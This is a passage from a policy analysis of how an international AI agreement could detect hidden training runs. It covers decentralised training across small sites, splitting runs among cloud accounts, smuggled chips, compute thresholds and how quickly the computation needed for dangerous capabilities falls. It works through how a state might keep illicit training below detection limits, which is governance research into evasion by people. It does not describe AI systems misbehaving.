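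In ordinary training, a single fault can interrupt the whole run, but with their method the other groups of chips keep training. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

### What developers have trained over the internet

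*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. The communities' training runs provide the best evidence about small sites, and the table compares three of them with a single 1 MW site of 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Model | Participants | Parameters | Training FLOP | Time at one 1 MW site |
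|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 at once | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 1.7 days |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 at once | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 14 days |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 over the whole run | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 18 hours |

Covenant-72B is the largest known run of this kind. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives its limit as 20 participants, each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The run used about a fortieth of GPT-4's estimated computation and a thousandth of Grok 4's. A single undisguised building too small for satellites to recognise reliably could have done the same work in two weeks, so runs of this size don't need to be spread out to escape notice.

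Covenant-72B was reasonably good for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which used nearly twice the computation. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models learned from different data, and better data could have hidden a loss from distributed training. A large run over many sites doesn't guarantee a capable model. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give with four options per question.

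Pluralis-8B came closest to training on home computers. Most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards, and they joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Each contributor held only one section of the model, so no machine needed enough memory for all of it. The machines therefore had to send intermediate results over the internet for every batch, which Avraham and colleagues made possible by compressing them about a hundredfold. Per unit of computing power, the system did 63% as much training as a centralised group of H100s.

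But Pluralis-8B trained at only 170,000 tokens per second, about as fast as 22 H100s at 40% utilisation. On the same basis, matching a 10 MW site would take around 150,000 contributors. A system that tracks only specialised AI chips would miss consumer cards, but a secret project would have trouble recruiting that many people.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while training runs for the leading models have grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks internet connections won't prevent this, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

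That forecast is less reassuring about states, which can buy chips or take them from their own companies. A state's main difficulty would be acquiring and running the chips in secret.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to divide among sites. Most of the work is generating attempts, which separate computers can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 participants generated attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. If this stage comes to take up more of the total computation, more of a secret run could move to scattered sites.

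### Joining a few large sites

Companies have more reason to link large data centres, because there may be no single location with enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre would connect them. The run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the total used to train Grok 4.

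The design uses ordinary training, in which the sites average their gradients after every step, so it avoids the losses of DiLoCo. A step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. The amount of data is a bigger problem. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

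This is a calculation, but companies have tried training across distant sites on a smaller scale. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with its newer version of DiLoCo, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

We can infer little about tiny sites from Epoch AI's design, because its smallest data centre would be 30 times the smallest size that satellites can reliably pick out, and ordinary internet connections couldn't carry the traffic. In the same article, Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to 560 million parameters.

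A state with several sites of a few megawatts each and good connections between them is a more worrying case for the 10 MW threshold. It would need only a handful of copies of the model, a range that researchers have tested. If splitting the run across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute, the eight do the useful work of about 5.3 sites. Eight sites just under 10 MW each could then complete the equivalent of a 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days.

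The state would also have eight buildings to hide. If each had an independent 10% chance of discovery, observers would have a 57% chance of finding at least one. To bring that down to 10%, the state would have to cut the risk at each site to about 1.3%, probably by making the sites smaller.

### What modelling suggests about very small sites

Modelling by Rahman suggests that developers could carry out training runs above existing and proposed legal limits by spreading each run over sites too small to require registration, but the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run.

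The model extrapolates far beyond published experiments, which have used at most a few dozen full copies of an AI model and less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic about how well distributed training works at untested sizes. At least one assumption was too pessimistic. The model originally assumed that sites could compress their updates 16-fold, but Covenant-72B later managed 146-fold with negligible loss. But larger runs might also reveal problems that don't appear with 20 participants. The finding is a good reason to write rules that cover small sites, but it is not evidence that anyone could carry out such a run today.

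### More sites, more ways to be caught

Splitting a run across many sites makes each site harder to notice but makes the whole project larger. The table combines Epoch AI's naive extrapolation with two illustrative values for each site's risk of exposure over the whole run. It again assumes that the sites' risks are independent.

| Sites | Computation needed, compared with one site | Chance of at least one exposure at 0.1% per site | At 1% per site |
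|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 0.8% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 6 times | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The extra computation requires either more chips or a longer run. Someone has to buy any extra chips, then install and repair them at every site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the 16-chip registration limit, relies heavily on this argument. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that a secret run would need tens of thousands of unregistered sites, each visited by technicians, and concludes that the run would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

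That conclusion depends on what happens after the first site is discovered. Raiding a hidden 10 MW data centre stops the run inside it, but a run spread over thousands of small sites barely slows when it loses one. Rahman notes that a regulator might not be able to prove that the site belonged to a larger operation. MIRI hopes that inspectors could find evidence linking a site to the rest of the network, but concedes that an operator can make this hard. Unlike a run in one building, the network has to exchange its updates over outside connections. But these updates can be as small as Covenant-72B's 2 gigabytes, about the size of a downloaded film.

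MIRI has also changed its proposed registration rule. The original version counted only computing speed, so a site could stay below the limit by using chips with a lot of memory for their speed, and still have enough memory to hold its own copy of a large model. The new rule also requires registration of any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many sites. These figures are also uncertain, because they come from a simulation that extrapolates to untried scales. The direction of the effect is more certain, because sites with less memory must either train smaller models or divide each copy among several locations.

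Tracking chips from the factory avoids the question of site size. The number of unaccounted-for chips limits a secret run whether they sit in one building or ten thousand, and spreading the run over many sites makes it less efficient. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats large scattered collections of chips, along with hidden data centres, as something verification must rule out. MIRI would have governments locate a very large share of existing chips when an agreement begins.

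### Runs split among cloud accounts

A developer could also rent chips and split a run among several accounts or cloud companies, keeping each part below the size that providers must report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid money-laundering checks. They argue that providers could detect a split run by combining records they mostly keep already, such as the hardware each customer rents, how long each job runs and how much data goes in and out.

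The argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they share reports with one another or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist say that this sharing is only partly in place and that the main difficulty would be getting the United States, Europe and China to cooperate. The assumption about the number of providers may also be weak, because a developer who splits a run into small enough parts could use companies that could never host the whole run.

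They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they would count it as a success if detection forced the run to take three years or more. A violator willing to train for 740 days falls between those two figures. A state that trains on its own chips would leave no records with a foreign cloud company.

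## How much computation dangerous capabilities need

A hidden training run matters only if the resulting model gives its owner a dangerous capability. The danger level is the least training computation needed to produce a specific dangerous capability with the methods available at the time. The closest nuclear equivalent is the test yield, several kilotons, that a state needs to develop a new thermonuclear weapon.

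Nobody knows the equivalent number for AI. The draft agreement with the 16-chip registration limit acknowledges this, although it proposes to ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Superintelligence is AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

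### Dangerous for what, and in whose hands

Most of the public evidence concerns hacking. An attacker must find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

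The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million of free use, so more searching may explain much of the rise. A security start-up claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. The danger level is therefore probably lower for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

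For biological weapons, the type of training data may matter more than the amount of computation. A former US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold implies that the government thought a specialised model could be worrying with a thousandth of the computation.

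Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about AI that can do AI research by itself, because it could build much stronger successors within months or a few years. They cite median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for this ability. Nobody has converted these dates into FLOP.

The danger also depends on who uses the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that risk depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks. Anthropic's partners, for example, used Mythos Preview to repair their own software. The same model might help a state's large hacking agency work faster, or give a small criminal group an ability it never had.

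A model can do more if it gets more computation for each task after training. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests that rate hacking tasks by how long they take a human. Raising the token budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5, without further training. A danger threshold set in training FLOP therefore assumes some budget for running the model.

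### Training computation as a proxy for danger

Heim and Koessler give a three-step argument for judging models by their training computation. More computation lowers a model's prediction error, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower error tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise; for example, prediction error falls smoothly, while the ability to complete a particular task can seem to appear suddenly. So Heim and Koessler call computation a very crude proxy for risk.

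Defenders of limits based on training computation argue that the alternatives are harder to use. A developer can calculate a run's total computation before starting, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Using the same methods, a developer who cuts computation to stay under a limit gets a worse model. The cost of large runs also keeps most people from attempting them. At 2024 rental prices, they estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

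Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute limit only as a first filter. Developers whose models pass the limit would then test them for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine what precautions to take. This works if companies cooperate, but regulators can't test a secret model. An agreement that depends on detecting hidden runs therefore relies on the compute limit more than they intended.

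*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base any fixed limit on. Better data and training techniques can replace computation, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker's examples include Aya 23 8B, which easily beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

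That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the limits are set in FLOP, not parameters. Training a small model on a lot of data can take as much computation as training a large one on little. Newer figures from Epoch AI avoid this problem by listing estimates of training computation beside each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Eight points on this index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

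| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
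| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | No estimate | 159 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the estimated computation. Epoch AI labels the totals for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if Grok 4's were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have used only about a ninth as much. The two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.5 all used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European limit, yet score far higher than GPT-4, which used more.

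Events have supported Hooker's view of fixed limits, but they have given less support to the suggestion that very large runs don't matter. The highest scores in Epoch AI's list belong to closed models from the richest companies, although those companies haven't published their computation totals, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from computation. Hooker also noted in 2024 that no deployed model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have since passed it.

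### Compute limits in laws and proposals

Governments and campaigners have chosen limits anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the numbers in four proposed agreements. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Rahman summarises the laws.

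| Law or proposal | Training FLOP | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Developer reports the run and its security practices |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer evaluates the model and tests it for misuse |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer must be transparent and report incidents |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Authorities must approve and monitor the run |
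| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Developer needs a licence |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Developer needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban |

Hooker found that neither the US order nor the EU law justified its compute threshold. Both thresholds were precautionary, since they mostly applied to models that did not exist yet. California later chose the same threshold as the US order, 10²⁶ operations.

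Scher and colleagues give three reasons for choosing 10²⁴ FLOP. They prefer to be cautious because nobody knows where the danger begins and a limit that is too high could be catastrophic. They also note that several models close to the leading ones took only slightly more computation, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴. Finally, they expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will then produce a more capable model than it does today.

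The proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000, probably because the people proposing them have different aims as well as different views of the risk. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed Grok 4, while a limit of 10²⁴ would have forbidden every model in the table above.

Two of the proposals also limit the speed of computing sites. Miotti and colleagues would ban sites faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100-equivalents), and Aguirre would ban sites faster than 10²⁰ (100,000 H100-equivalents).

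### Where serious hacking ability appeared

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. This is the clearest recent case of a developer treating its own model as dangerous, so it is a natural starting point for estimating how much computation dangerous capabilities need.

There is no reliable public figure for its training computation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's abilities, quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, that the company used around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly what the long-term trend would predict, according to the analysis.

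Even an accurate total would show only that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for this level of hacking, not that 10²⁶ is too little. Epoch AI's comparison also includes a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through development, whose hacking ability was close to that of GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received was much better. If one project can produce models that differ this much, a limit that moves in factors of ten is an imprecise way to separate them.

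Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give another view of the danger level because they show how soon others catch up. The estimates for hacking are fairly close:

- The Decoder's article on hacking tests gives a lag of 5.7 months behind closed models.
- The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten.
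- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model.

Six to seven months before Epoch AI's October analysis was mid-March to mid-April. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April, so GLM-5.3 had at best only just matched it. But GLM-5.3 is already useful to an attacker. Epoch AI found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

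Training totals for these newer models are mostly missing too. Epoch AI estimates 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GLM-4.7, from December 2025, but lists no figure for its successors GLM-5 and GLM-5.1.

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used 32 billion and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as *Kimi K2* (2025) reports, which makes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the same amount of data and 1.9 × 10²⁵ with twice as much. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would have required 1,600 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on.

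If Greenblatt's guess is about right, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with perhaps a fiftieth to a hundredth of the computation used for Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 may be well behind Mythos Preview at hacking, so this doesn't show that the smaller amount is enough for the same ability.

### Why the danger level falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. They improve the model's design, the training procedure and the data. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. If a capability first appears at D₀ FLOP and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

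**D(t) = D₀ / rᵗ**

If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that first needs 10²⁷ FLOP would need 10²⁶ after about two years and 10²⁵ after a little over four. If efficiency improves by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes it would under an agreement, the same reductions would take almost six years and more than eleven years.

More recently, Moonshot's Kimi team reports that Kimi K3's design, training and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Capability scores have also risen with little change in computation. DeepSeek's score rose four points between May and December 2025, while its estimated total training computation rose only 5%. The confidence intervals for those two scores overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

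The average rate of progress may not apply to small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and found that they accounted for only a small part of the improvement Ho and colleagues had estimated. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with computation. If so, a violator with a small hidden site would benefit less from progress than the threefold figure suggests, and the danger level would fall more slowly at the bottom of the range than at the top.

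Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can produce comparable capabilities with substantially less computation, possibly below any legal limit. Distillation may explain part of the difference between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4. If so, comparing them overstates how much the methods themselves have improved. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it is better for spreading existing capabilities than for creating new ones. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it also limited who could train models on its outputs.

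The way to reach dangerous capabilities with the least computation is to train a finished model further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in its original training computation would. The further training usually takes about 1% of the original computation, and it took 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. These figures date from 2024. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so 1% may now be too low for the best results.

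For Kimi K2.5, whose parameters are public, 1% of the original training compute would be 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. A site with 16 H100-equivalents could perform that much computation in a little over 100 days. This amount would also be below the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for further training.

Heim and Koessler would leave this extra computation out of the count because it is small and because developers modify the same model many times. The EU law suggests including it, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. The difference is minor for a regulator choosing which companies to supervise, but important for a government looking for secret projects, since a small amount of extra training could be all that a violator needs to do.

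If an open-weight model already has a dangerous capability, a violator can download the model instead of training one. A trends report from AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Finding hidden training runs can therefore help only against dangerous capabilities that downloadable models still lack.

### Why the newest dangers may still need the largest runs

Better methods help the leading developers too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that a more efficient method lets more people reach a given capability and lets those with the most computation reach capabilities that nobody had before. They expect that the largest developers will usually discover new dangers first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same prediction in defending compute limits.

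Mythos Preview fits this pattern, as far as anyone can tell. It came from one of the richest developers, and open-weight models took at least six months to approach it. But without knowing how much computation its training used, nobody can say how much of its lead came from a larger run.

If the computation in leading runs keeps growing about fivefold a year and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the best models gain the equivalent of about 15 times more computation each year. Secret runs of constant size gain only from the better methods, so the models they produce become more capable every year but fall further behind the best ones.

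Whether that lag makes a hidden model safe depends on the danger. AISI argues that defenders can use stronger closed models to prepare before open-weight models catch up in hacking. A hidden model cannot exploit a flaw that defenders have already repaired. Defences against a biological weapon could take much longer than a software update, so a model that can help build such a weapon may remain dangerous long after better models exist.

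As the largest runs grow, a fixed limit also covers more models. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Hooker proposes adjusting the limit so that it always applies to the top few percent of each year's models. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower limits as methods improve, or to raise them if models above the limit turn out to be harmless.

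A moving limit like Hooker's would suit a regulator with a small staff, but it would work less well for a ban on dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help build a weapon keeps that ability when other models overtake it. A ban on large runs would also stop defenders from getting ever stronger models, while better training methods would continue to reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training as well as the training itself.

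## What an agreement can do when dangerous training falls below the detectable size

An agreement that depends on finding secret data centres works only while training a dangerous model takes more computation than a state could carry out unnoticed. That gap is shrinking because better training methods reduce the computation a dangerous model needs, while more efficient chips let a site that is too small to find do more computation. Once the gap closes, a state could train a dangerous model without building anything that outsiders can reliably recognise.

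### When the two quantities meet

Let D₀ be today's danger level and T₀ the largest training run that would escape notice today. Suppose that the danger level falls by a factor of r each year, and that a given amount of power delivers h times more computation each year. The two quantities meet when D₀/rᵗ = T₀ × hᵗ, which gives

**t = ln(D₀/T₀) / ln(r × h)**

As a hypothetical example, let T₀ be 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the 100-day total for a 10 MW site full of H100s. Let D₀ be 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the speculative figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The danger level then starts at about 29 times the detection threshold.

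- If the danger level falls threefold a year and chips stay the same, the two meet after 3.1 years.
- If chips also deliver 1.4 times more computation per watt each year, they meet after 2.3 years.
- If an agreement slows these rates to 1.5 and 1.06, they meet after 7.2 years.

Progress in training methods affects the date much more than progress in chips. Slowing only progress in training methods delays the date from 2.3 years to 4.5, while slowing only progress in chips delays it to 2.9.

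The starting values matter at least as much as the rates, and they are less certain. The table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Years until they meet, at recent rates | At the slowed rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| Danger level ten times lower, or detection threshold ten times higher | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Danger level ten times higher, or detection threshold ten times lower | 3.9 | 12.2 |
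| Training run of 740 days instead of 100 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

A tenfold error is quite possible. Nobody knows the danger level to within a factor of ten, and researchers can't rule out a disguised site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise the detection threshold tenfold. If the true danger level is 10²⁵ FLOP, a dangerous training run can already be too small to detect.

The last row shows a weakness in the 7.2-year figure, because slow progress favours long runs. At the slowed rates, a 740-day run could begin after 2.9 years and finish after about 4.9, while a 100-day run couldn't finish until year 7.5. At recent rates, the 100-day run finishes first, after 2.6 years. So if a violator is willing to train for 740 days, the slowdown in this example delays the dangerous model by a little over two years rather than five.

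These dates are also based on the assumption that satellites are the only way to find a site. Witnesses, chip records and intelligence agencies could still expose a smaller site, though with less certainty.

### Which controls fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" to mean the size of run or site at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: finding existing hidden chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and preventing violations at those sites. As the size at which training becomes dangerous falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

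Watching declared chips should work for longer. Inspectors would monitor every chip in a declared building, so smaller forbidden runs there wouldn't be harder to notice. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to check the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator could cut the power to the whole site. The cost would rise as more organisations became able to train something dangerous, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular size at which the method would stop working.

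The supply of new chips is also fairly easy to control, because few companies are involved. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Governments could halt production at any factory that refused to let inspectors track its chips.

Control of chip factories would eventually weaken too. If a dangerous model needed only a few simple chips, a state might be able to make them in a secret factory. But that factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so searches for data centres would fail before control of factories did.

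This ranking has two important gaps. It covers only specialised AI chips, but if the danger level were low enough, consumer graphics cards would matter too, and nobody tracks those from the factory. It also assumes that governments apply the controls properly. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and mistrust between them might cause trouble well before any technical limit does.

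A review of eight proposals found that they focus mostly on monitoring declared sites, one of the tasks that should remain most reliable. The review does not recommend that researchers switch to looking for hidden sites, because progress there may be harder. Most other responses try to make an agreement depend less on finding those sites.

### Setting the limit far below the danger level

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also limits any group of chips outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, move them to monitored facilities and track new ones. It would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

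The low training limit leaves room for training methods to improve. In the hypothetical example, the dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That requirement would fall to the limit of 10²⁴ in 6.3 years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or in 17 years if they improved by 50% a year. Until then, no legal run could produce the model.

The chip limit supports the training limit, since 16 H100s would need almost five years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also make violations easier to prove, since 17 unregistered H100s in one place would break the rules whatever they were used for. If law-abiding owners registered their chips, investigators could focus on the buildings that remained unexplained.

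But a stricter rule doesn't make a hidden site easier to detect. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would be illegal under the agreement, yet satellites probably couldn't distinguish it from a hotel. It could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 29 days. A low limit therefore restrains companies, universities and governments that intend to comply much more than it restrains a state determined to cheat.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would also give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They see some danger that governments would abuse the new powers. They think the agreement is still worthwhile because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. They envisage a halt that might last for decades. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would have little reason to accept a limit this strict.

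Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, so they also describe a staged alternative that builds up gradually to the full agreement. Gradual steps would be easier to negotiate, and inspectors could gain experience along the way. However, methods and chips would keep improving during the early stages. In the hypothetical example, if they improved at recent rates, a three-year build-up would use up the 2.3-year margin before the strict rules took effect.

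### Controlling the supply of chips

Tracking every new chip to a monitored site would limit a violator to the chips it had hidden before the agreement began and any it stole later. These chips would fail over time and be hard to replace.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting alone document nearly 300,000.

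Even the lower figure is a serious problem for an agreement. An operator that gathered 290,000 H100-equivalents in one place could reach the hypothetical danger level of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Smuggled chips probably belong to many owners, so a single project would have access to only some of them. But a government could take control of the chips, and sales records would be of little help in finding them.

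More chips may be smuggled under export controls than would go missing under an agreement. American officials are now trying to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them. Under an agreement, both governments would have promised to cooperate, and inspectors could follow chips from the factory to their final location. The smuggling estimate is therefore a better guide to how many poorly documented chips would exist on the agreement's first day than to how many would go missing afterwards.

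Supply control also does nothing to stop better methods from bringing a dangerous model within reach of a fixed stock of hidden chips.

### Restricting research on better methods

Because training methods have a large effect on the crossing date, an agreement could try to slow their improvement directly. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, but does not settle exactly which research to ban.

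One of the most useful measures would be to have inspectors, or software acting for them, review the code for every large training run. A violator might develop a new method on a small secret cluster and then want to use it in a large run, which would need a large, monitored cluster. The review could then reveal the undeclared method. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted methods don't explain.

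Known AI developers would face closer supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agreement could place auditors in AI companies in the same way. AI systems could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets.

Making the research illegal would probably reduce it greatly even without perfect enforcement, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

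Experiments can be much smaller than training runs. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of them using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is half the proposed registration limit. Measured by total computation, about half took less than about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could complete in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

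Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a secret laboratory would need more chips to find out which of its ideas were worth using. Monitors therefore have a better chance of detecting research on methods for the largest models than research on methods that make small models more capable, but the small-model methods would help a hidden project most.

If AI systems could do the research themselves, a secret project would need little more than chips and would be harder to police. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for research restrictions, especially once AI systems can do this. The restrictions were supposed to make finding hidden chips less urgent, but they would then depend on it.

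Governments that monitor researchers' computers, interview researchers and review their work before publication could also use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

### Accepting that some projects will stay hidden

An agreement could try to keep any secret project too far behind to matter, rather than try to prevent all secret training. *AI 2040: Plan A* takes this approach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China place nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI capability together, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

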